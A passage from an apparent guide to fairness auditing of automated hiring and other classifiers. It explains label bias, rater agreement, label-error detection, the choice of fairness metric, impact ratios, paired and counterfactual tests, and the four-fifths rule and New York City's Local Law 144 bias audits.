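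An auditor should therefore also compare the label among people with the same value of the second measure. In the example, able men and able women are equally likely to get the mark, which correctly shows no bias. In the hospital data, the matching comparison is between the costs of equally ill Black and White patients. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness, but ordinary random error in it cannot easily explain why care for Black patients cost less than care for White patients with the same count. Black patients were sicker on average, so random error would tend to make them sicker than White patients with the same count, and hence more expensive.

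The second measure, a count of diagnoses, may share some of the bias in costs because doctors can record a diagnosis only for patients who come to see them. Obermeyer and colleagues also used test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, but patients still have to take the tests.

### Reading a sample again

When a label came from someone reading a record, other people can reread a sample of the records to check it. The usual shortcut is to check only the positive labels, which can miss serious errors. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example from a study of pay in which a language model had labeled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it labeled remote were remote according to their text. But a check of those labels would not have shown that the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, or that the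 missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs it caught. The pay difference arose because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and better-paid jobs had longer postings.

Farahat recommends sampling from both the positive and the negative labels in every *stratum*, a subset of similar records, with two readers who follow a written rule and cannot see the outcome. In a fairness audit, the strata should include group. In case 1, which has 200 overlooked women, new readers who check only marked applicants will find every mark correct. If they also read one in ten of the unmarked applications, 50 from men and 70 from women, and judge correctly, they should find no able men and about 20 able women. Each unmarked application they read represents ten, so the estimate is 200 overlooked women, with a margin of error of about 70 either way. There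 could still be up to about 30 overlooked men, even though the readers found none among 50. This small sample is enough to distinguish case 1 from case 2.

The readers should not see the original mark, the classifier's decision or, where possible, the applicant's sex. In Farahat's data, a reader's judgments of remote status varied with pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salary as when the salary was hidden, though Farahat calls this evidence suggestive.

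Re-labeling works best when the record contains the information needed to assign the correct label. Reviewers can usually tell from a job posting whether the job is remote, but they cannot tell from an application whether the person would do the job well. New recruiters who shared the first panel's distrust of career breaks would review the 70 women's applications and conclude that the panel had overlooked nobody.

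### Agreement between raters

If several people labeled each record, the auditor can check whether they agree as often about women as about men. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between labelers out of their framework because it matters less for quantitative measurement, but it is essential when the label is a human judgment.

Raw agreement rates are not comparable between groups with different base rates. Two recruiters who each say yes to half of the men at random will agree about 50% of them. If they each say yes to 30% of the women at random, they will agree about 58%, because they will usually both say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the recruiters agree about 80% of the men and 80% of the women, kappa is 0.60 for men and 0.52 for women, so after correcting for chance their judgments of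 women are less consistent.

The sources of disagreement matter as well. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a rater's label as

label = true value + item difficulty + rater's stable tendency + momentary error.

Recruiters' labels can contain three kinds of error. Some applications are ambiguous and difficult for everyone, some recruiters are consistently strict, and any recruiter can make occasional mistakes, such as when tired. To separate these errors, an auditor needs several recruiters to read each application and some of them to read it twice. Chew and colleagues found all three in a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their formula gives each rater a single tendency across all items, so an auditor should estimate it separately for men's and women's applications. Otherwise, a recruiter who is lenient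 with men and equally strict with women would appear neutral.

Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. In case 1, every recruiter might overlook the same 200 women, and kappa would be 1 for both sexes.

### Statistical detection of suspicious labels

Some methods look for label errors without correct labels to compare with. *Confident learning* trains a model on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, repeating this with different parts until every record has a prediction. It then flags records that the model confidently assigns to a class other than their label. The confidence threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class across the records labeled with it.

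*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses this to audit labels by group. In image segmentation, a person outlines an object, such as a face or a tumor, and every pixel is labeled as inside or outside the outline. Using 30,000 face images, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no outlines altered to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the women's outlines and 15.0% when they shrank half. The men's rate stayed near 3%. The method also correctly indicated whether the outlines were too small or too large.

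The ordinary fairness comparison performed worse on the same images. Parikh and colleagues measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the recorded ones for each sex. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the gap in overlap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, which made the model look fairer. Measured against the original outlines, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

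The detection method failed when the researchers shrank every woman's outline, because the model learned that small outlines were correct for women and the signal weakened. The estimated shortfall in outlined area was 6.1% when half the outlines were wrong and 2.9% when all of them were. The method also missed a subtle change in images of cells, where one annotation style produced outlines about 4% larger than another. Switching the whole affected group to the larger style left its suspected error rate almost unchanged, at 9.9% instead of 10.1%.

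The third failure was on photographs of skin lesions, which had no artificial errors at first. In one collection, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or lesions may be harder to outline there, and the method cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, used a different signal. An influence function estimates how much each training example contributes to the model's mistakes on test examples, without retraining the model. The researchers relabeled 20% of the handwritten nines in a training set as fours. At one cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. On chest X-rays, a harder task, mislabeled images only tended to have higher scores than correctly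 labeled ones. The researchers created all the errors themselves and put them only in the training data, so the test labels were free of them. An auditor whose test labels come from the same recruiters as the training labels cannot assume that the test labels are free of the recruiters' errors.

These methods are most useful for choosing which records people should read again, as long as the sample also includes records that were not flagged. They find labels that break a pattern, so they work least well when the errors follow a consistent pattern. In case 1, if a model learned the recruiters' marks as well as the classifier did, its predictions would match all 200 wrong marks.

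## Choosing which kind of metric to use

An auditor who only wants to diagnose a system can use both kinds of metric, and Wachter and colleagues recommend testing as broadly as possible with both. The choice matters when the results conflict, because someone then has to decide which gap the owner should correct. Demographic parity and equalized odds usually conflict when recorded base rates differ.

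An auditor can narrow the choice by asking four questions. Is the audit concerned with who receives the decision or with who is harmed by its mistakes? Are the recorded outcomes trustworthy? If base rates differ between groups, is the difference real, and if so, is it unjust? Will outcomes be recorded in time for the audit?

### Benefits, burdens and mistakes

Selection rates are most informative when a positive decision is worth about the same to everyone who receives it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) compares three imaginary systems. An employer picks applicants for interview, all of them qualified enough to benefit from one. A lender approves loans, which help borrowers who can repay and harm those who default. A clinic gives a preventive treatment with severe side effects to people it predicts will develop a deadly disease.

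An auditor can compare selection rates for the interviews directly, because each invitation is a benefit. For the loans and the treatment, the same comparison would count a ruinous loan or an unnecessary treatment as a benefit, so the auditor needs labels to know who would have repaid or fallen ill.

An auditor concerned with mistakes must also decide which kind to compare. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* suggests comparing false positive rates when the decision imposes a burden, such as denying bail, and false negative rates when it provides a good, such as showing someone a relevant job advertisement. Groups with equal error rates can still be harmed unequally. Being refused a loan does more harm to someone whom other lenders also tend to refuse, and neither kind of metric measures that difference.

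### Two assumptions about the data

Error rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them, so Weerts and colleagues rule them out as a test of fairness when the label mismeasures the intended outcome. The auditor then has to rely on an assumption about the labeled people instead of the label.

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian named two assumptions about recorded data in 2016. "What you see is what you get" means that the data show people roughly as they are, so a recorded difference between groups is real. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike in the intended outcome, so any recorded difference comes from distortion in the data. In Yeom and Tschantz's analysis, the first assumption supports equalized odds and the second supports demographic parity. People who want to avoid amplifying disparities can therefore disagree about the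 metric because they disagree about whether the recorded differences are real.

Calibration may not suit the first assumption, because applying a threshold to calibrated scores can amplify a disparity without limit, as Yeom and Tschantz point out. They are answering an argument they attribute to Reuben Binns, that if calibrated scores accurately describe how qualified people are, nobody loses out to someone less qualified. Suppose 61% of men and 59% of women are qualified, and a crude score gives every man 61 and every woman 59. The score is calibrated for both sexes, but an employer who sets a threshold of 60 invites every man and no women.

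Many cases fall between the two assumptions, because the data can be distorted even when the groups really differ. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) note in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that writers often present the assumptions as opposites. Suppose, in a variant of the hiring example, that 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women could do the job, and the recruiters overlook 100 of those women. An employer that invited exactly the able applicants would select 50% of the men and 40% of the women, and so fail demographic parity. It would also fail equalized odds, because its recorded false positive rate would be 0% for men and 14% for women. Yeom and Tschantz propose a test for such cases with an adjustable parameter for how biased the labels are. The auditor has to supply its value, and could estimate it, for example, by rereading a sample of the records.

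### Checking an assumption against the data

An auditor cannot prove either assumption from the file alone but can sometimes use it to rule one out. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) assume that a fair world exists, add a process that distorts the records of that world, and derive what the resulting data must look like. In their model of label bias, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the person's group and true label. They apply the model to two small invented files that give the number of people with a favorable label at each level of education.

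| | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A, men | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 | 45 of 63 (71%) |
| File A, women | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| File B, men | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| File B, women | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 40 of 90 (44%) |

Suppose an auditor of file A believes that men and women are equally likely to deserve the favorable label and that label bias explains the gap. No man with only a bachelor's degree has the label, and every man with a doctorate has it. If label bias had changed a fixed share of men's labels in either direction, one of these two groups would contain exceptions. The men's labels must therefore be correct, and their true base rate is 71%.

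Two thirds of the women with doctorates have the favorable label, so the process removed it from at most a third of the women who deserved it. Since 10 women have the label, at most 15 deserved it, or 41% of all the women. This is well below 71%, so the auditor's two beliefs cannot both be true unless the counts are too small to be representative.

File A does fit another fair world, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to deserve the label. Favier and colleagues call this assumption "We're All Equal" too, but it concerns people with the same recorded characteristics rather than whole groups. At every level of education the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as would happen if the process removed the label from a third of the deserving women. Correcting the labels would raise the women's base rate to 41% and leave the men's at 71%. Equal selection rates would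 therefore go much further than correcting label bias, and an auditor would need another reason to demand them.

For file B, the auditor's original beliefs are consistent, but the shared true base rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and nothing in the file narrows that range.

People missing from the file cause a different problem, because their absence can distort selection rates. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women have a degree, and that 80% of people with a degree and 20% of those without one are qualified. A classifier that invites everyone with a degree selects half of each sex. Suppose the file then omits half of the qualified women at random. Of every 1,000 women, 750 remain, and 300 of them have a degree. In the file, the classifier selects 50% of men and 40% of women, although its decisions have not changed. An employer that closed this gap by inviting some women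 without degrees would select about 58% of all women, compared with 50% of men.

Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a fair model's predicted probabilities. An auditor who suspects that a file omits qualified members of one group should therefore not aim for a gap of zero in that file.

These checks require accurate label probabilities for every combination of characteristics, which are rarely available for small groups. They also assume that the bias is unrelated to characteristics such as education. The check for equal base rates is also weak unless some people are almost certain to receive one label or the other.

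### When a real difference is unjust

An auditor who knows that a difference is real may still not accept it as a justification. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Binns in which records show that women repay loans less often than men. The records may be misleading because lenders were more lenient with men who paid late. Or they may be accurate because women are more often single parents, who find repayment harder.

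Hertweck and colleagues call the second cause *life's bias*, meaning circumstances that lead people with the same innate potential to develop different abilities. "We're all equal" can therefore mean either that groups have equal potential at birth or that they have equal ability at the time of the decision.

A natural moral argument for demographic parity is that people should not be denied a loan because of things they are not responsible for, such as a clerk's error or the circumstances in which they grew up. On this argument, a decision-maker should enforce parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and the recorded gap comes from mismeasurement or from unjust circumstances that kept people from realizing that potential (unjust life's bias).

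Whether a particular case of life's bias is unjust depends on the theory of justice applied. Luck egalitarians accept only inequalities for which people are responsible. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect native talent, as long as social class does not influence them and the arrangement benefits the least advantaged most. Some philosophers see no injustice in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. An audit cannot settle this dispute, so the auditor should have the owner state which causes of a real difference it considers acceptable.

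Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule they have built, because it fails in both directions. Parity can be right even where there has been no injustice. In their example, a rescue service responding to a flood sends drones to the crowded city rather than the suburbs, because they are likely to save the most people there. One ethnic group lives mostly in the city and another mostly in the suburbs, because each mildly prefers its own company. People in the city are ten times as likely to be rescued. Everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody has mismeasured anything or treated the suburban group unjustly. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the service should move toward equal chances, though perhaps not all the way, because more people would die under full equality. They consider this example less conclusive than their example against parity, which concerns a disease.

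### The argument from EU law

Wachter and colleagues make a legal case for metrics that do not use recorded outcomes. They distinguish *formal equality*, which means applying the same rules to everyone, from *substantive equality*, which means removing the disadvantages that make equal rules produce unequal results. They argue that EU non-discrimination law pursues substantive equality, and that a system that accurately reproduces the past is therefore not neutral.

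In 2020, after the pandemic canceled school-leaving exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results. This capped the grades of strong pupils at schools with weak records, which disproportionately lowered the grades of ethnic minority pupils. The algorithm worked as designed when judged by how well it reproduced past results.

The legal argument turns on *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A claimant first has to show the disadvantage. The defendant must then show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. According to Wachter and colleagues, relying on a metric such as equalized odds weakens the defendant at both stages:

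- An accurate classifier that satisfies the metric will often reproduce the disparity in its labels. The claimant may then need to show only that a significant disparity has long existed in, say, hiring.
- A rule is necessary only if no less harmful alternative would achieve the same aim. Metrics that a perfect copy of the labels can fail are such an alternative, because they let the decision-maker choose which differences to accept.

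Anyone who uses metrics that rely on recorded outcomes to make decisions in a field with a history of inequality should prepare a justification before a court demands one. This argument does not apply to using the same metrics for diagnosis. It also does not require a quota, because courts do not expect exact demographic parity and also consider how many people a system affects, how badly it affects them and how large the gap between groups is. Wachter and colleagues favor conditional demographic parity, with the conditioning variables published so that others can challenge them. They acknowledge that EU law does not yet clearly impose a general duty to act against inequality in advance, and they expect courts and legislators to decide which disparities are acceptable.

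The second stage is weaker. Wachter and colleagues find it hard to imagine a case in EU law where a target-dependent metric would be the less harmful choice. But they warn that enforcing demographic parity in lending could lead lenders to give loans to people who cannot repay them, which could bankrupt some of those people and deepen the inequality. Because a loan can harm someone who is wrongly approved, a lender could reasonably argue that comparing error rates is the less harmful option.

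### Objections to demographic parity

The clearest case against demographic parity comes from medicine, where actual needs can differ between groups. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe disorder that begins before birth. Every fetus starts with the same risk, but pollution raises it, and mothers in a "green" group live near chemical factories because discrimination has kept them poor. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines in the child. A test perfectly predicts which children need the treatment.

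Suppose 40 of every 1,000 green pregnancies and 20 of every 1,000 orange ones need the treatment. A clinic that follows the test treats green patients at twice the orange rate, and so fails demographic parity. It can equalize the rates by leaving 20 green children to develop the disorder, by giving 20 healthy orange children migraines, or by doing some of each. Every option harms someone and helps nobody. Yet the rule based on responsibility demands parity here, because the groups have equal potential and the difference is unjust. The rule must be wrong, since withholding treatment does nothing to correct the injustice, which lies in where the mothers live.

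Hertweck and colleagues argue that many decisions can harm people in the same way as this treatment, which harms those who do not need it. Admission to a university that is too demanding may hurt a student, and release on parole may hurt a prisoner who reoffends and returns with a longer record.

A second objection is that an owner can equalize a metric by treating people worse. In case 1, where the classifier invited 500 men and 300 women, the employer could reach demographic parity by inviting only 300 men, without inviting any more women. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection* to equality. Weerts and colleagues apply it to equalized odds, so it does not favor either kind of metric. If a diagnostic model is less accurate for one group, adjusting its thresholds cannot make it more accurate for that group. The developers can equalize the error rates only by making some decisions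 about the other group partly at random, which helps no patient. When the number of interviews is fixed, however, each place that one group loses goes to someone else.

The third objection is that a general wish for equality does not lead to demographic parity, because it leaves open what should be equal. Weerts and colleagues argue that the answer should take into account how much each decision helps or harms the person who receives it. Equal treatment rates gave the green and orange patients unequal health. Equal interview rates give applicants equal benefits if every interview is worth the same, but they do not compensate for a worse education or guarantee anything about the rest of the hiring process.

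Even when the groups are alike and the label is biased, the value of parity depends on how the owner achieves it. If biased managers lowered every woman's appraisal score by the same amount, lowering the threshold for women by that amount would undo the bias. But if a disease causes fewer symptoms in one group, so that doctors miss more cases, treating more people in that group helps only if someone can tell which of them are ill. Weerts and colleagues therefore warn against treating a fairness metric as a target. An auditor who finds equal selection rates should ask how the owner equalized them.

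### Whether labels will arrive in time

Sometimes the auditor has no choice because the outcomes haven't been recorded yet. A lender that predicts default within the first year has to wait a year for the first complete labels. Until then it can compare selection rates, but it can only calculate error rates from older data, and the applicants may have changed since.

Waiting will not show whether applicants the lender turned down would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to lend to some of them, perhaps chosen at random, and few banks would do this just to measure fairness. An auditor who wants error rates should settle before launch who will collect the labels and which people they will cover.

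### Two published decision aids

Wachter and colleagues offer a checklist for choosing a metric. If the user is only diagnosing disparity, either kind will do. Otherwise, the user asks whether the field has a history of unacceptable inequality and whether the local law pursues formal or substantive equality. If the field has such a history and the law pursues substantive equality, Wachter and colleagues recommend a bias-transforming metric. They advise presuming that such a history exists unless the user can show otherwise or a court has found the disparity justified.

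*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* offers three questions to guide the choice of metric. What goods or burdens does the decision distribute? Which past injustices could the algorithm make worse? How will the metric affect other aims, such as giving a human expert scores that mean the same thing for every group? The paper also includes a table of each metric's strengths and weaknesses.

Neither aid includes a question about whether the label is reliable. The checklist comes closer, because its presumption of inequality makes users suspicious of labels in most fields. But it treats an accurate record of an unequal society the same way as an inaccurate record, and the two need different remedies.

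Either aid could mislead a hospital using the health-care score that predicted costs instead of illness. Under the checklist, a hospital in the EU would choose a bias-transforming metric. The simplest, demographic parity, would have suggested that the score favored Black patients. Conditional demographic parity could have revealed that it disadvantaged them, but only if the hospital compared equally sick patients, and no question on the checklist prompts it to look for a measure of sickness. Under the other aid, the hospital would compare false negative rates because the program provides a benefit, but it would compute them from costs, the label that concealed the problem.

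*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* discusses faulty labels in its sections on the sources of bias and how to reduce it. Those sections recommend finding a better outcome to predict and warn that most technical corrections assume the recorded outcome is the true one. A reader who consults only the paper's advice on metrics would miss this warning.

The table below puts the label first. It shows which comparison should carry the most weight when the two kinds of metric disagree.

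| What the auditor has established | Comparison to rely on most | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label is sound, and the owner can defend the reasons for any difference in base rates | Error rates | Someone may later show that the reasons are unjust |
| The label is sound, the difference is unjust, and the decision benefits everyone who receives it | Selection rates | The owner may equalize them by selecting fewer people |
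| The label is sound, the difference is unjust, and the decision helps only the people who need it | Error rates | The injustice that caused the difference remains |
| The label is biased, and there is evidence that the groups are alike | Selection rates | Equal rates do not show that the right people were selected |
| The label is biased, and the groups may also differ | Error rates on a sample with better labels | The sample may be small, or the new labels may share the old bias |
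| Labels have not arrived yet | Selection rates, and error rates later | Unequal errors go unnoticed in the meantime |

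## Auditing without recorded outcomes

An auditor who has no outcome labels, or who distrusts the recorded ones, can still do much of an audit. The auditor needs a list of the people the classifier evaluated, its decision on each of them and each person's group. Paired tests also require a way to submit new applications. The auditor first decides whom to compare, then computes selection rates and the impact ratio, repeats the comparison among similar people, and finally runs paired tests with altered applications.

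### Deciding whom to compare

To calculate a selection rate, the auditor has to choose a denominator. For the employer, this could be everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied or everyone whose application reached the classifier.

The impact ratio can depend on which pool of applicants the auditor counts. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and an online form rejects anyone who has taken a long career break, which removes 500 women and no men. The classifier then invites 500 men and 250 women, half of each remaining group. The impact ratio is 1 among the applicants who reached the classifier and 0.5 among all applicants. The auditor can find the cause by tracking women's share of the pool at each step. Here it falls from a half to a third before the classifier makes any decision.

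Filtering can also happen before anyone applies. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company so known for not hiring women that only strong female candidates apply. The company knows this and makes sure it accepts men and women at equal rates. A classifier trained on its past decisions learns to hold women to a higher standard, yet it selects men and women at equal rates.

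An audit can compare the applicants with outside reference data, such as national statistics. If women make up a much smaller share of the applicants than of the reference population, something may have kept them out. But the reason may also be that few women have the training the job needs, so the best reference group is people who could do the job, though they are much harder to count.

### The impact ratio and its margin of error

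The employer's classifier invited 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.76. Another year's applicants would give a slightly different ratio, so the auditor should publish an interval. The usual method uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of about

√((1 − r₁) / x₁ + (1 − r₂) / x₂),

where r is a group's selection rate and x is the number of people selected from it. Here that is √(0.62 / 380 + 0.50 / 500), or 0.051. The logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.84. The matching interval for the gap runs from 8 to 16 percentage points. The auditor can be confident that the classifier invites men more often, but not that the ratio is below 0.8.

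Audit results should include the gap between groups' rates as well as the ratio, because the ratio, unlike the gap, depends on which decision the auditor counts. If a test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which suggests little disparity, but women fail five times as often as men (10% against 2%). A ratio can also make a small gap look alarming. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one point, but their ratio is 0.5.

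### Comparing people within strata

Conditional demographic parity compares groups' selection rates among people who are alike in some respect. Suppose the employer's 2,000 applicants had applied for two jobs, a warehouse job with many openings and an office job with few.

| | Men applying | Men invited | Women applying | Women invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 750 | 450 (60%) | 450 | 270 (60%) |
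| Office job | 250 | 50 (20%) | 550 | 110 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 380 (38%) |

For each job, the classifier invites men and women at the same rate. The 12-point gap arises because more women applied for the job that was harder to get.

Suppose instead that the rows are labeled "fast track" and "standard track", that the men and women are equally experienced, and that a manager assigned each applicant to a track. Every number stays the same, and the classifier still satisfies conditional demographic parity. But the gap now comes from the manager, who put 75% of the men and only 45% of the women on the fast track. An auditor who compares people within tracks would find nothing wrong.

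The same numbers can arise in both situations, so the auditor has to find out who set the variable. If the employer or its software did, the auditor should treat the variable as a decision and audit it too. The impact ratio for getting onto the fast track is 0.6, worse than the 0.76 for getting an interview. If applicants chose for themselves, the variable is a more plausible explanation for the disparity, although an employer that advertised its warehouse jobs mainly to men would still have influenced their choice.

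Some auditors average the gaps across strata to get a single figure, which can hide gaps in opposite directions. For example, a classifier that favors men by 10 points for one job and women by 10 points for another equally popular job has an average gap of zero. The auditor should therefore publish the gap for every stratum.

### Paired tests

Suppose the auditor runs a paired test on 1,000 real or realistic applications, using two copies of each that differ only in the first name, one a man's and one a woman's. The classifier invites only the man's copy in 60 pairs and only the woman's copy in 20. It treats the copies alike in the other 920.

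The evidence of an effect comes entirely from those 80 mismatches. If the name had no systematic effect, they would split about evenly, 40 each way, give or take 9. A split of 60 to 20 is far outside that range. The net effect is a 4-point advantage for men, with an interval of about 2 to 6 points, and changing the name changes 8% of decisions in either direction. Both figures matter because mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out in the net effect.

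Some screening systems, particularly those built on language models, can give different answers to the same input. The auditor should therefore submit identical copies first, to see how many of the answers differ.

The test changes a sign of a person's group and treats this as changing the group itself, which works only if the sign conveys nothing else. A first name also suggests age, class and ethnicity, so the auditor should use many names rather than one per sex. Other details can clash with the new name. If an application from "James" mentions captaining a women's football team, the classifier may react to the mismatch. If the auditor deletes the team from both copies, the test no longer covers a detail that may have kept real women from getting interviews.

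Because a paired test holds everything else fixed, it also fails to detect when a classifier penalizes career breaks, as in case 1. Field experiments in which researchers mail matched résumés to employers have the same limit.

### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed in 2017, lets the rest of the application change along with the applicant's sex.

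Suppose a classifier's score is 40 plus 4 points per year of experience, with a threshold of 60. A woman with four years of experience scores 56, and the classifier rejects her. A paired test that changes only her name leaves her score at 56, so the classifier passes the test.

Now suppose the auditor's causal model assumes that women lose two years of experience on average to caring for relatives. The calculation for counterfactual fairness then has three steps:

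- Work backwards from her record to what would have been there without the effect of sex, which is six years.
- Change her sex in the model.
- Recompute everything that follows, giving six years of experience and a score of 64.

She would have received an invitation as a man, so the classifier fails. If the model instead put the loss at half a year of experience, her score as a man would be 58, too low for an invitation, and the classifier would pass in her case. Comparing the average experience of men and women helps estimate the loss, but other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

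The two methods therefore test for different things. An employer may accept that a classifier should ignore names but not that it should make up for time spent on care. Whether it should is a moral question, like those about unjust differences in the previous section. An auditor who publishes a counterfactual result should also publish the causal model and show how much the result depends on the assumed effect.

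### The four-fifths rule and federal policy

The best-known use of the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify.

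*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and that it is not the legal standard for discrimination, though people often misread it as one. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they involve very few people. A company that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. One that selects five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be due to chance.

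The four-fifths rule can also mislead when auditors apply it to one tool in a longer process, because the impact ratios of successive steps multiply. If a résumé filter and a video interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85, both pass, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which fails.

The federal government has moved away from disparate impact, the legal idea behind the rule. *Disparate impact* is liability for a neutral practice that disadvantages a group, without proof that anyone intended it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order did not change Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. Applicants can still sue on this ground,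 and states and cities can still enforce their own laws.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes,

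impact ratio = selection rate for a category / selection rate of the most selected category.

For a tool that gives scores,

impact ratio = scoring rate for a category / scoring rate of the highest scoring category,

where the scoring rate is the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor computes the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The employer must publish the results, including the number of people whose category is unknown.

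Neither formula contains a recorded outcome, so the ratios cannot show whether the tool picked people who could do the job. They can also hide differences in selection itself.

An impact ratio that compares how often each group scores above the median can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all 20 could be men.

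**Pooled data can hide a gap.** DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) allows an audit to combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of position. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women at one company, and 20% of men and 15% of women at another. The impact ratio is 0.75 at both. If 250 men and 500 women apply to the first company, and 750 men and 500 women apply to the second, the tool selects 300 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women. The pooled impact ratio is then 1.

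**The ratios leave out people whose sex or race is unknown.** One of the rule's worked examples excludes 250 such people. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing race or sex.

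An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the category's numbers and the reason for leaving it out. In the same worked example, the only combined category with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.79. They are 17 of about 2,600 applicants, so an auditor could omit that ratio.

DCWP does not require statistical significance. In another of its examples, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit", and the women's ratio is 0.82. The method used above for the employer gives an interval from 0.60 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or none. Local Law 144 also does not require any particular ratio, so it allows an employer that publishes a bad result to keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

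The law covers people who have applied for a specific position and employees under consideration for promotion. DCWP confirms that it does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, even though a candidate pool can lose most of its women at this stage.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP kept no public repository, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

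Missing audits do not prove that employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders cannot tell a company that is ignoring the law from one that the law does not cover. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, is named after this situation.

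Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios. Of these, 96% were above 0.8, but 20% had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The high share above 0.8 is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a poor ratio can stop using the tool, or decide that the law does not cover it, and publish nothing. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the tools in the published audits could be violating the four-fifths rule once applicants whose sex or race is missing are taken into account. They also criticize the use of artificial "test data", which the law permits when real data are too scarce and for which DCWP sets no standards.

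In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

The city's official page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three requirements for using a tool: a bias audit within the past year, public information about that audit, and notices to employees or job candidates. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes changes at the agency since the Comptroller's audit, including a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division under Commissioner Sam Levine. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In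 *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Auditing with few queries and after updates

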